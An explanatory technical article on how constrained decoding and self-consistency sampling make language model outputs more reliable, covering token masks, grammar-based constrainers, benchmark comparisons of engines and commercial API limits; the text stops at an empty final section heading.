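# Constrained decoding and self-consistency sampling: how they make language model outputs more reliable, and where they fail

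## What do constrained decoding and self-consistency do?

Constrained decoding and self-consistency are two techniques for making the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, more reliable. Both work while a model is generating text, without changing the model. At each step, constrained decoding blocks any piece of text that would break a stated rule, so the finished output has the required form. Self-consistency samples several answers to the same question and returns the most common one. Programmers mostly use constrained decoding when other software has to read the output. Self-consistency suits questions with one short right answer, which a model finds on some attempts but not others.

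### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time. Each token is a piece of text, often part of a word, from a fixed set. *PICARD* (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021), a paper on generating database queries, puts the size of such a set in the tens of thousands. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the set, given the text so far. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a textbook, gives the example of "So long and thanks for", where the next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. Some rule picks a token, the program appends it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. In the textbook's example, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77 once "all" has been added.

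Decoding turns these probabilities into text. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, *Text Generation*, 2024). It is predictable and takes little compute, but choosing the most probable token at each step can produce a less probable text overall. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the most likely continuation has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding takes A and ends with a text of probability 0.18, although starting with B would have given 0.36. Greedy decoding also tends to repeat itself. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reported that methods which maximise probability produce text that is bland, incoherent or stuck in loops, and *Beyond Temperature* (2026) still lists such repetition as a well-documented fault.

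The alternative is sampling, which draws the next token at random in proportion to its probability. In the textbook example, sampling would pick "all" about 44 times in 100 and "that" about 8 times. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In effect, it raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The results for the four words above are as follows.

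| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 58% | 44% | 35% |
| the | 33% | 33% | 30% |
| your | 7% | 15% | 20% |
| that | 2% | 8% | 15% |

A low temperature T sharpens the probability distribution over tokens, and a high one flattens it. As T approaches zero, sampling behaves like greedy decoding, provided that one token is strictly the most probable, as Machine Learning Mastery's *Decoding Strategies and Output Control* points out. Many systems also exclude the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold.

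A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how to obtain it by putting a few worked examples into the prompt, the text that the user supplies. If asked how many cars are in a parking lot after two cars join the three already there, a model prompted this way first writes that there are three cars, that two more arrive and that 3 + 2 = 5, and then gives its answer. Many current models write such reasoning without any examples. Every token of the reasoning becomes part of the text on which later tokens depend, so an early mistake can make the rest of a solution wrong, as *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a survey by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes. For the same reason, two sampled runs on the same question can diverge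 in the first line and finish with different answers.

### Unreadable outputs and unstable answers

"Unreliable" covers at least two complaints about language models, and they call for different remedies.

One failure is that a program cannot read the output. Software often exchanges data in JSON, a text format made of named fields and their values. A person can easily understand the line `{"city": "Lyon", "nights": 3,}`, but a standard JSON reader will reject it because of the comma before the closing brace. The GDELT Project, which monitors the world's news media, used Google's Gemini models to divide material into stories. The project's *Using Gemini 2.5's Structured Outputs To Enforce Consistent Stable JSON Output* reports that with some prompts up to half of the JSON objects were invalid, and that a growing library of clean-up routines did not solve the problem.

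The other complaint is that the answer changes from one run to the next. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a woman who has nine eggs left to sell at $2 each. Two sampled solutions reach the right answer, $18, by different routes, and a third makes a mistake and reaches a wrong answer. All three are readable English with a clearly marked final answer, so a user who received only the third could not tell from its form that the number was wrong.

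Constrained decoding addresses unreadable outputs. The developer specifies the required format in advance, commonly in JSON Schema, a standard language for saying which fields and types a piece of JSON data must have. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how the software then works out, after every token, which tokens could validly come next and lowers the probability of all the others to zero. The next token is still sampled using the model's probabilities, but only from the valid tokens.

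Self-consistency addresses unstable answers. The user prompts the model for a chain of thought, samples several complete solutions instead of taking the single greedy one, discards the reasoning, counts the final answers and selects the most common one. The literature often calls this a majority vote, although the selected answer may come from fewer than half the samples. The method rests on Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on their final answer more often than faulty ones do.

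Neither method replaces the other. A schema that requires a number in the field "price" allows 18 on one run and 26 on the next. Voting requires a program to find and compare the answers, so the outputs must have a somewhat regular format. In the arithmetic tests of Wang and colleagues, the program took the first number after the phrase "The answer is", which worked because most outputs followed the pattern of the examples in the prompt.

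### Asking, checking and retrying

A developer can get JSON without constrained decoding by describing the format in the prompt, checking the output, and asking again if the check fails. *Structured outputs*, a handbook page from the software company Modular, lists as an advantage that this approach works with virtually any model or provider. The check can be any program, including one that tests content, such as whether the lines of an invoice add up to its total. Every retry is another call to the model, which takes more time and money, and all the attempts may fail.

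The number of retries needed depends on how often the model gets the format right without constraints. In tests that OpenAI published in August 2024, a model trained to follow complicated schemas matched them 93% of the time without constraints and 100% with constrained decoding. If attempts were independent, a 7% failure rate would fall to about 0.5% after two attempts and 0.03% after three, which is low enough for many applications. The older model gpt-4-0613 scored below 40% on schemas of this kind, and at that rate more than a fifth of requests would still fail after three attempts. The real failure rates after retrying would probably be higher than these estimates, because a model that gets one awkward part of a schema wrong is likely to get it wrong again.

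Providers now present constraints as a way to avoid this loop. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Structured outputs* lists the usual faults of unconstrained output, such as broken syntax, missing fields and inconsistent types, and promises that schema violations will no longer require retries. OpenAI's current guide, also titled *Structured outputs*, makes much the same promise, except for refusals and responses that are cut off.

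### Valid and correct

Constrained decoding controls the form of an output. An output is valid if it follows the stated rule, and correct if its content is right. Suppose a model must solve 8x + 31 = 2, whose solution is x = −3.625, and the rule requires a JSON object with a single numeric field named x. The output `{"x": 3.625}` is valid but incorrect, because it is missing the minus sign. The sentence "x is −3.625" is correct but invalid, so a program that reads JSON can't parse it.

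Constrained decoding guarantees that an output has a valid format, but not that its content is correct. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) makes this distinction explicitly in a task where a model produces parse trees, which show how the words of a sentence group into phrases. The constraint forces each tree to contain every word of the sentence, close every bracket it opens and use only recognised labels. A tree can meet all these conditions and still attach a phrase to the wrong verb. Google's *Structured outputs* likewise advises developers to check the values in their own application even when the JSON is syntactically correct.

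Self-consistency aims at correctness, but it works by choosing the answer that most samples agree on, which can be wrong. Cai and colleagues separate random error, which differs from sample to sample, from systematic error, which the samples share. Drawing more samples can reduce the random error while leaving the systematic error unchanged. If a model misinterprets a question in the same way every time, the vote will unanimously favour an answer based on that misinterpretation.

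### Where the methods come from

Enforcing constraints while a model generates text dates back to at least 2006, in work by Tromble and Eisner. *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search* (Hokamp and Liu, 2017) introduced an influential version for neural machine translation. It forces given words or phrases, such as a client's preferred terminology or a human editor's correction, into a translation. The method builds on beam search, which keeps several partial outputs so that one with a less probable start can still be chosen. Grid beam search also groups these partial outputs by how much of the required wording each contains. In a simulated English-to-German editing session, three rounds of corrections of up to three words each raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a human reference translation, from 18.44 to 43.92. Part of that rise was inevitable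 because the corrections came from the reference itself. The method is still in wide use, and *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (2026) corrects a bias in it.

A required phrase may appear anywhere in a sentence, whereas a computer language restricts every token. In 2021, Scholak and colleagues introduced PICARD, which applies such restrictions to SQL, the language used to query databases. It runs a parser alongside the model and rejects invalid tokens as the model writes the query. *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022) gives two examples of what PICARD filters out: a count with nothing between its brackets, and a query on a table named "vocal" in a database that has no such table. With the language model T5-3B, PICARD reached 75.1% accuracy on Spider, a test of turning English questions into SQL, according to ServiceNow's *PICARD algorithm achieves state-of-the-art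 performance for text-to-SQL*. The nearest competitors scored between 68% and 71%. PICARD still got about one question in four wrong.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* then extended the approach from single tasks to any output that a formal grammar can describe. A formal grammar is a finite set of rules that define which strings are well formed. The paper included grammars for 14 language-processing tasks. But the method needs the model's full set of probabilities at every step, which commercial services such as OpenAI's did not provide. Their customers had to wait for the providers to build in the constraint themselves, as OpenAI did in August 2024.

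Self-consistency is more recent. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues had a model generate many candidate solutions and trained a second model, a verifier, to choose the best. Chain-of-thought prompting followed in January 2022, at first with greedy decoding. Two months later, Wang and colleagues at Google, some of whom had also worked on chain-of-thought prompting, sampled many solutions and chose the most common final answer instead of training a verifier. With 40 samples per question, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%, without further training or human labelling.

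### The tests that recur

That set of problems is GSM8K, one of five tests that researchers use again and again to measure these methods.

- GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 grade-school mathematics word problems from Cobbe and colleagues, of which 1,319 form the test set.
- MATH-500 is a sample of 500 from the 5,000 test problems of MATH, a broader and harder mathematics collection; *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* (2024) is among the papers that use it.
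- GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a school competition of 15 problems, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer.
- HumanEval contains 164 short programming tasks in Python, and a solution counts as correct if it passes the tests that come with the task.

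## How does constrained decoding force an output to fit a rule?

Constrained decoding acts at one moment in each step of generation, when the model has computed its probabilities but no token has yet been picked. A separate program, the constrainer, reads the output so far and computes a mask, a list that marks every token as allowed or blocked. Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, set out the loop that most systems follow:

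1. Update the constrainer with the newest token.
2. Compute the mask.
3. Run the model to get a probability for every token.
4. Set the probability of each blocked token to zero and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1.
5. Choose one of the remaining tokens, by sampling or greedy decoding.
6. Stop if it is the end-of-text token. Otherwise append it and go back to the first step.

The guarantee depends on the mask being correct. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) defines a correct mask as one that allows a token exactly when some further text could still make the output valid, and allows the end-of-text token exactly when the output is already valid. If the mask allows too much, the model can write text that no continuation makes valid, while blocking too much rules out valid answers.

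Suppose a schema requires one true-or-false field named "paid", the output may contain no spaces, and the model's vocabulary has only ten tokens. The only valid outputs are `{"paid":true}` and `{"paid":false}`. The table shows the mask at each step as the model generates `{"paid":true}`, with 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a blocked one.

| Output so far | `{"` | `paid` | `":` | `true` | `false` | `}` | `,` | `yes` | `Sure` | end |
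|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `{"` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `{"paid` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `{"paid":` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `{"paid":true` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `{"paid":true}` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At five of the six steps, only one token is allowed, so its probability becomes 1, no matter how low it was before. Even if the model assigned a probability of 0.9 to `Sure`, the start of a chatty reply, the output would begin with `{"`.

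The model has a choice only at the value. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.12 to `true`, 0.28 to `false`, 0.45 to `yes` and a total of 0.15 to all other tokens. The feasible mass, the total probability of the allowed tokens before masking, is 0.12 + 0.28 = 0.40. Dividing each allowed probability by 0.40 gives 0.3 for `true` and 0.7 for `false`. Masking preserves their ratio at this step, but over a whole output it can change how likely one valid answer is compared with another.

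A program can get the same probabilities without computing a full mask. It draws a token, tests it, and if the test fails, sets that token's probability to zero and draws again. Guidance's *llg go brrr*, an article about the open-source constrainer llguidance, points out that the model cannot start on the next token until a draw succeeds, which in the worst case means going through the whole vocabulary. A mask depends only on the text so far, so the computer's main processor can prepare it while the graphics processor runs the model. The constraint adds almost no delay if the mask is ready before the model finishes, which leaves between 0.1 and 10 milliseconds per token to compute it, depending on the model and the hardware.

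### Patterns and finite-state machines

A regular expression is a compact notation for a set of strings, such as dates, phone numbers or decimal numbers. For example, `[0-9]+` means one or more digits. Software can convert the expression into a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads each character. A string matches if the machine can read all of it and finishes in an accepting state. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) describes how to derive a mask from this machine. It calls a state live if some path from it leads to an accepting state, and dead otherwise. The mask allows a token if its characters take the machine to a live state.

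The current state contains everything about the earlier text that affects which tokens may come next. In *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, Willard and Louf (2023) used this to look up the mask from the state. Their example uses a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`. At the start, the mask blocks only `A`. If the model picks `1`, the same four tokens remain allowed, because the number may still get a decimal point. If it picks `.2`, only `42` and `1` remain allowed, because a second decimal point would break the pattern.

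Willard and Louf's program builds an index before generation starts. It runs every token in the vocabulary through the machine from every state, and lists under each state the tokens that the machine can read to the end from there. During generation, the constrainer tracks the current state and looks up its list. The average lookup time doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary, whereas the usual approach had been to test every token at every step. The index takes time to build, and it needs more memory as the number of states grows. Willard and Louf released the method in a software library called Outlines.

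In one of their demonstrations, they asked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, what year the linguist Noam Chomsky was born. Without a constraint, the model answered that it was about 1895, near Paris. With a pattern that required 19 followed by two digits, it answered 1952, which fit the pattern but was wrong, since Chomsky was born in 1928.

### Nested structures need a stack

A JSON list can contain other lists, to any depth, and every opening bracket needs a closing one. No finite-state machine can check that the brackets match at every depth. Suppose a machine has 100 states. Reading 100 opening brackets takes it through a sequence of 101 states, counting the starting state, so at least one state must repeat, say after 40 brackets and after 70. Because the machine is in the same state after both texts, it responds identically to whatever comes next. If it accepts 40 closing brackets after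 the first text, it also accepts them after the second, where 30 brackets are still open.

A context-free grammar, which Chomsky described in 1956, can express nesting because its rules may refer to each other and to themselves. One rule might define a list as an opening bracket, some items and a closing bracket, and another might define an item as a string or a list. A pushdown automaton can enforce such a grammar. It is a finite-state machine with a stack, a store in which the program adds and removes entries only at the top. In *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024), each grammar rule has its own small machine. When one rule refers to another, the automaton saves its return position on the stack, and it removes that position when the inner rule is complete.

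Bhat and colleagues give an example with sums in parentheses. After `1`, the decoder blocks a closing parenthesis because the stack is empty. After `(1`, which ends in the same character, the decoder allows one because the stack contains an open parenthesis.

A stack can grow without limit, so no table can list a mask for every possible stack. Willard and Louf's index therefore cannot be applied directly to rules that need a stack. They proposed an extension that also looks up the contents of the stack, and later systems handle the problem in other ways. Many schemas limit how deep the nesting can go, so software can convert them into regular expressions, which don't need a stack.

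### When tokens and grammar symbols do not line up

Grammars and language models divide text into different pieces, a mismatch called token misalignment. Software that checks a grammar usually has a lexer, which groups characters into symbols such as numbers, strings and brackets, and a parser, which then checks the order of those symbols. A model's token may be one whole symbol, such as `true`, part of one, such as `tru`, or several, such as `}]`. In one JSON example from Guidance, the token `","` closes one string, adds a comma and opens the next string.

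A simple constrainer might allow only tokens that stay within one grammar symbol. Its output would still be valid, but it would block the combined tokens that models normally use, such as whitespace followed by a quotation mark. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a model writing a person's details as JSON could not use that combination, so it produced a tab instead and continued in a layout it would otherwise have been unlikely to use. They also tested accuracy on 400 GSM8K questions with answers in JSON. The language model Mistral 7B got 41.5% right without a constraint and 30.8% with a simple one.

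Their own system, DOMINO, keeps the combined tokens. Before generation, it computes which symbols each token would begin, continue or finish from each state of the lexer, and arranges these sequences in a tree. During generation, the parser walks through the tree for the current state and drops every branch that the grammar does not allow. The tokens on the remaining branches form the mask. After `(12`, for example, a short walk finds further digits, `+` and `)`, and a longer one also finds `+1`. A full walk finds every valid token, so the constraint does not rule out any valid output. Accuracy was 41.8% with the full walk but only 10% when the walk stopped after two levels of the tree, because missing tokens still forced the model into irregular spacing.

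In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) group tokens by the symbols they can produce. Their example has two symbols: B is an `a` followed by one or more `b`s, and C is an `a` followed by one or more `c`s. From the start, the token `aba` completes one B and begins another symbol, which could be B or C, so the table lists BB and BC for this token. If the grammar requires B and C to alternate, the parser accepts BC, so the token is allowed. Many tokens produce the same sequence of symbols, so the parser can test each sequence once and then look up all its tokens in a reverse table.

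Park and colleagues also found errors in existing constrainers. Some blocked tokens that they should have allowed, and some never finished preparing even simple grammars. In November 2026 Bhat and colleagues reported that Park and colleagues' own design, GreatGramma, also had a bug that could allow the end-of-text token in the middle of an unfinished symbol. Bhat and colleagues corrected the bug and used the proof checker Lean to prove that the new version computes exactly the right mask. The proof assumes that whitespace can separate symbols without changing their meaning, which may not hold in languages such as Python, where indentation matters.

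### How constrainers avoid testing every token

Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and Google's Gemma 3 has one of 262,000. Running a general parser on every token at each step is very slow. According to *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026), the work at each step grows, in the worst case, with the size of the vocabulary multiplied by the cube of the text's length.

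XGrammar can check most tokens in advance because their validity does not depend on what is deep in the stack. Inside a JSON string, for example, `hello` is always allowed. The token `"]` closes the string and then a list, so it is valid only if the string is in a list. For each position in the grammar, XGrammar precomputes which tokens are always allowed, which are always blocked and which depend on the rest of the stack. At each step, it looks up the results for the position at the top of the stack and tests only the third group. With a JSON grammar and the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, that group has at most 1,134 tokens. XGrammar reduces this maximum to 120 by also checking in advance what can follow each rule. For example, an opening parenthesis can never follow a JSON string, so XGrammar can rule out, without checking the stack, any token that closes the string and adds an opening parenthesis.

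This preparation takes time, which is a problem when the grammar keeps changing. An AI agent may be able to call hundreds of external tools, each with its own schema, and the set of tools can differ between requests. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore prepares most of the stored results only when generation first needs them, and reuses them when grammars share a part. Ambiguous grammars could also make the number of states in the pushdown automaton grow exponentially, so the new version replaces it with an Earley parser, which keeps a list of partly matched rules and where each began. The new version can also switch grammars within one response. The model writes freely until it produces a tag that names a tool, and the constrainer then enforces that tool's schema until the arguments are complete.

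The constrainer llguidance, which OpenAI had adopted for its structured outputs by May 2025, computes each mask from scratch but tests many tokens together. It arranges the vocabulary in a tree, so that tokens with the same first characters share a branch. An example from Guidance uses the pattern `[0-9]+` and twelve tokens: `a`, `ab`, `an`, `and`, `ant`, `1`, `10`, `103`, `108`, `1e`, `1e1` and `1e2`. The letter `a` fails, which rules out the first five tokens at once. The digit `1` passes, as do `0` after it and `3` or `8` after that. The letter `e` after `1` fails and rules out the last three, so llguidance checks all twelve tokens with six character tests. The lexer handles nearly all such tests, and llguidance needs the slower parser for only 0.1% to 1% of tokens.

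The tree helps less inside a string, where almost every token is allowed and few branches can be skipped. For these cases, llguidance groups tokens made of ordinary characters by length. At the start of a string that the schema limits to 20 characters, for example, every token in the group of up to 10 characters is valid, so llguidance can allow the whole group without testing each token. Of about two million masks from a benchmark of JSON schemas, 45% allowed at most 2% of the vocabulary, and the shortcut applied to another 54%.

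*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method that avoids testing individual tokens during generation. A token is valid only if the stack meets a certain condition. For `}]`, the stack must show an object directly inside a list. Li, Dong and colleagues proved that a finite-state machine can always check such a condition by reading the stack as if it were a string. Before generation, the method combines the machines for all the tokens into one, in which each final result corresponds to a ready-made mask. The constrainer then reads the stack once per step, and the time this takes depends on the stack's depth, not on the size of the vocabulary. In their tests on programming languages, the method computed masks up to 700 times faster than the best existing one. Preparing a complex grammar can take a long time,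 so they recommend that model developers do it once and share the results.

### Equivalent grammars, different speeds

Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that two grammars allowing exactly the same strings always produce the same masks, since the mask depends only on which strings are valid. Computing those masks can take more work with one grammar than with the other, so decoding speed can differ.

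One example is a rule that allows any string of the letters a and b, so the mask never blocks either letter. Two grammars can express this rule. The first defines a string as either nothing or one letter followed by another string. It can parse any given text in only one way, so the work per letter stays constant. The second defines a non-empty string as either one letter or two shorter non-empty strings joined together. It can parse `aba` in two ways, as `ab` plus `a` or as `a` plus `ba`, and a text of ten letters in 4,862 ways. Even a parser that records all the possibilities in compact form must add t(t − 1)/2 entries when it reads letter number t, which is 4,950 entries for the hundredth letter.

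The result applies to constrainers that keep a record of every possible parse, and rewriting the grammar in the first form avoids the overhead. Some constrainers do some of this rewriting automatically. XGrammar, for example, copies very small rules into the rules that refer to them, which made its masks about four times faster to compute in one test.

### Enforcing variable names and types

A program can be grammatically correct and still fail to compile. It may use an undeclared variable or pass a number to a function that requires text. A fixed context-free grammar can't rule out these errors in general, because the valid names and types depend on what the program has declared so far.

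One solution is to let the rules change as the program grows. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes a constrainer that keeps a table of declared names. Each new declaration adds a name, and wherever the program refers to a variable, the mask allows only names in the table. This ensures that the names exist, but not that the program compiles or does what the user wanted.

Adding a rule partway through generation can also change how the text already written should be parsed. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (Hua, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles this without parsing everything again from the beginning. The system records every position where a particular kind of expression could come next. When a new rule defines an expression of that kind, the system adds the rule at those positions and works out only what changes as a result. This gives the same result as parsing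 the text again, but the system can only add rules, not change or delete them.

Types need a more complex check. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an unfinished program in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. The program stores a number in the variable `num` and ends with `parseInt(num`, but `parseInt` requires text as its first argument. The table compares five ways to continue.

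| Continuation | Grammar only | Grammar and types | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | blocked | blocked | the parenthesis is still open |
| `ber` | allowed | blocked | the program has no variable called `number` |
| `()` | allowed | blocked | a number is not a function |
| `, 10)` | allowed | blocked | `parseInt` would receive a number |
| `.toString()` | allowed | allowed | this converts the number to text |

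When the decoder enforced only the grammar, CodeLlama 34B generated `, 10)`, and the program did not compile. When the decoder also enforced types, the model generated `.toString()`.

The constrainer has to determine whether an unfinished program can still be completed correctly. An ordinary compiler can't do this because it is designed to check finished programs and would report errors in almost any unfinished one. Mündler and colleagues built an automaton that parses the program as the model writes it and records the declared variables and their types in each state. When an expression has the wrong type, the automaton searches for operations that could produce the right one. For example, a number has the method `toString`, which returns text, so the numeric variable `num` can start the argument even though the argument must be text.

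Their system draws and tests one token at a time instead of computing a full mask. The model does not have to run again for each new draw. At least one token always passes, because the program so far can be completed and the vocabulary includes every common single character.

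## What does the guarantee cover, and what does it cost?

Constrained decoding guarantees that a finished output obeys the rule as the constrainer implements it, which may differ from the rule the developer wrote. The guarantee doesn't cover an output that stops early, or anything the rule doesn't specify, such as whether a price is correct.

A constrainer is sound if every output it allows is valid, and complete if it allows every valid output. Suppose a schema requires a whole number from 1 to 10. A constrainer that allows any whole number is complete but unsound, because it allows 47. A constrainer that allows only 1 to 9 is sound but incomplete, because it blocks 10. A model that would have answered 10 then has to give a different number.

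Unsoundness is easier to detect. A validator, a program that checks finished JSON against a schema, will catch the 47, but no check of the output can reveal that the model would have answered 10, because the number it gave instead is also valid.

### How many real schemas the engines handle

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six constrained decoding engines on schemas that people had written for real software. Four of the engines are open source (Guidance, llama.cpp, Outlines and XGrammar), and the other two are commercial services from OpenAI and Google. More than half of the 9,558 schemas collected came from public code on GitHub. Others define functions that a model can call, or settings for Kubernetes, a system for managing servers.

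For each schema, an engine produced one output by greedy decoding. The open-source engines ran a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and had 40 seconds to prepare the schema and another 40 to generate the output. Geng and colleagues used three measures:

- Declared coverage is the share of schemas that the engine accepts without an error.
- Empirical coverage is the share for which the output also passes a validator.
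- The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, so it measures how far a developer can rely on an engine once it has accepted a schema.

The table shows declared and empirical coverage for three groups of schemas. The medium GitHub schemas have 30 to 100 fields, and the hard ones have 100 to 500.

| Engine | Function calls: accepted / valid | GitHub medium: accepted / valid | GitHub hard: accepted / valid |
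|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% / 90% | 100% / 38% | 100% / 13% |
| Guidance | 98% / 96% | 79% / 69% | 60% / 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% / 95% | 77% / 57% | 61% / 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% / 93% | 79% / 52% | 69% / 28% |
| Outlines | 99% / 95% | 72% / 29% | 47% / 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% / 89% | 13% / 12% | 9% / 9% |

On the hard schemas, Guidance tripled the share of valid outputs but still failed on more than half. OpenAI's service accepted few of these schemas, but its output was valid for all those it accepted. Google's service accepted 86% of the function-call schemas, and its output was valid for all of those, but it accepted fewer than 1% of the medium and hard GitHub schemas. Outlines accepted nearly half of the hard schemas but ran out of time on most of those. It could take between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to process features such as limits on the length of a list. The commercial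 services ran their own models, so their shares of valid outputs are not directly comparable with the others.

One valid output does not prove that a constrainer is sound, since a model may follow a rule that the constrainer fails to enforce. Geng and colleagues therefore used the official JSON Schema Test Suite as well, in which each schema comes with examples marked as valid or invalid. Without using a model, they split each example into tokens and passed these to the constrainer one at a time. A correct constrainer accepts every valid example in full and blocks every invalid one. The table gives the number of categories, out of 43, in which each kind of failure occurred at least once.

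| Engine | Schema rejected | Valid example blocked (incomplete) | Invalid example allowed (unsound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| llama.cpp | 37 | 18 | 7 |
| Outlines | 42 | 16 | 8 |
| XGrammar | 3 | 5 | 38 |

XGrammar accepted almost all schemas but often did not fully enforce them, so a developer using it would still have needed a validator. Guidance usually rejected what it could not enforce. It passed every test in 13 categories, and no other engine did so in more than one category.

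The project behind Guidance published the benchmark, and these results are for software from late 2024. OpenAI's service did not then support limits on numbers or text patterns, which about 1,800 of the collected schemas used. It now supports both, so it would probably accept more of the schemas.

### When a constraint saves time

Computing masks takes time, but a constraint can also make generation faster. In the earlier `{"paid":true}` example, the mask left only one possible token at five of the six steps. A program can append these forced tokens itself, and the model can process several of them at once instead of generating them one by one. In Guidance, this is called fast-forwarding.

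Geng and colleagues measured the effect with Llama 3.1 8B on a single graphics processor. They compared only schemas that all the engines could process, because an engine that handles only simple schemas would otherwise look fast. The table gives median results for the function-call schemas.

| Engine | Time to prepare the schema | Time per token | Total time | Tokens in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
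| No constraint | none | 15.4 ms | 1.08 s | 65 |
| Guidance | under 0.01 s | 6.4 ms | 0.50 s | 42 |
| llama.cpp | 0.05 s | 30.0 ms | 1.47 s | 43 |
| Outlines | 3.48 s | 30.3 ms | 4.84 s | 40 |

Guidance produced the whole output in less than half the time it took without a constraint, partly because the constrained outputs were shorter. About 16 of the 42 tokens in Guidance's output were forced. Fast-forwarding helps less when a schema forces fewer tokens. With the Kubernetes schemas, only about 4 of 29 tokens were forced, and Guidance reduced the time per token from 15.3 to 9.5 milliseconds.

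With Guidance, the first token took 0.24 seconds instead of 0.10. XGrammar could not run on the same software as the others, so Geng and colleagues compared it with Guidance in a separate test, where XGrammar took 67 milliseconds per token and Guidance took 37. All these tests processed one request at a time, so the results may differ on a commercial server that handles many together.

### What the commercial services support

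OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each support only part of JSON Schema. The table compares the documentation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Optional fields | no, but a field may allow the value `null` | up to 24 per request |
| Schemas that refer to themselves, such as a comment with replies that are also comments | yes | no |
| Minimum and maximum for a number | yes | no |
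| Text patterns | yes | simple ones |
| Limits on the length of a list | yes | only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
| Fields that the schema does not name | no | no |
| Limits on size | 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting | 180 seconds to prepare the schema |

In *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, Google announced support for several of these features, including schemas that refer to themselves and limits on numbers. Google warns that its service may reject very large or deeply nested schemas. A developer on Google's forum complained, in *Please document allowed schema complexity*, that this warning is too vague, so users have to find the limit by trial and error.

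A schema that breaks one of these limits normally produces an error before the model generates any output. The limits exist because some features take a lot of computation to prepare. According to Anthropic, each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar's set of states, so ten optional fields would make that part about a thousand times larger. Anthropic's service is slower the first time it receives a schema, and then stores the prepared grammar for 24 hours after its last use. It also adds a description of the format to the prompt, and the customer pays for those tokens.

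A service may accept a schema and still return output that does not match it, most often because the model refuses the request or the output reaches the length limit.

In Anthropic's service, a safety refusal takes precedence over the schema. OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field so that a program can recognise them. A constraint can also prevent a refusal the model would otherwise have given.

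An output that reaches the length limit may end in the middle of a word, as in `{"paid":tr`. The constrainer ensures that a valid continuation exists, but not that the model finishes it before the limit. If the prompt doesn't ask for JSON, a model using OpenAI's older JSON mode, which enforces valid JSON but no particular schema, may write spaces and line breaks until it reaches the limit. JSON permits any amount of whitespace between symbols, so every step is allowed, but the output never becomes a complete object.

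Both services mark refusals and cut-off outputs, so a program can check for them. Anthropic's documentation describes another exception, which the service does not mark. When a schema lists the permitted values of a field, the output may differ from them in capitalisation. For example, if the list contains "Conversation topic 3", the model may return "Conversation Topic 3". This is unsoundness, and a program that looks for an exact match will fail. Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalisation when comparing values.

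These exceptions may be rare for ordinary schemas. The GDELT Project described its JSON output as nearly flawless after it began sending a schema to Gemini.

### Valid outputs with wrong content

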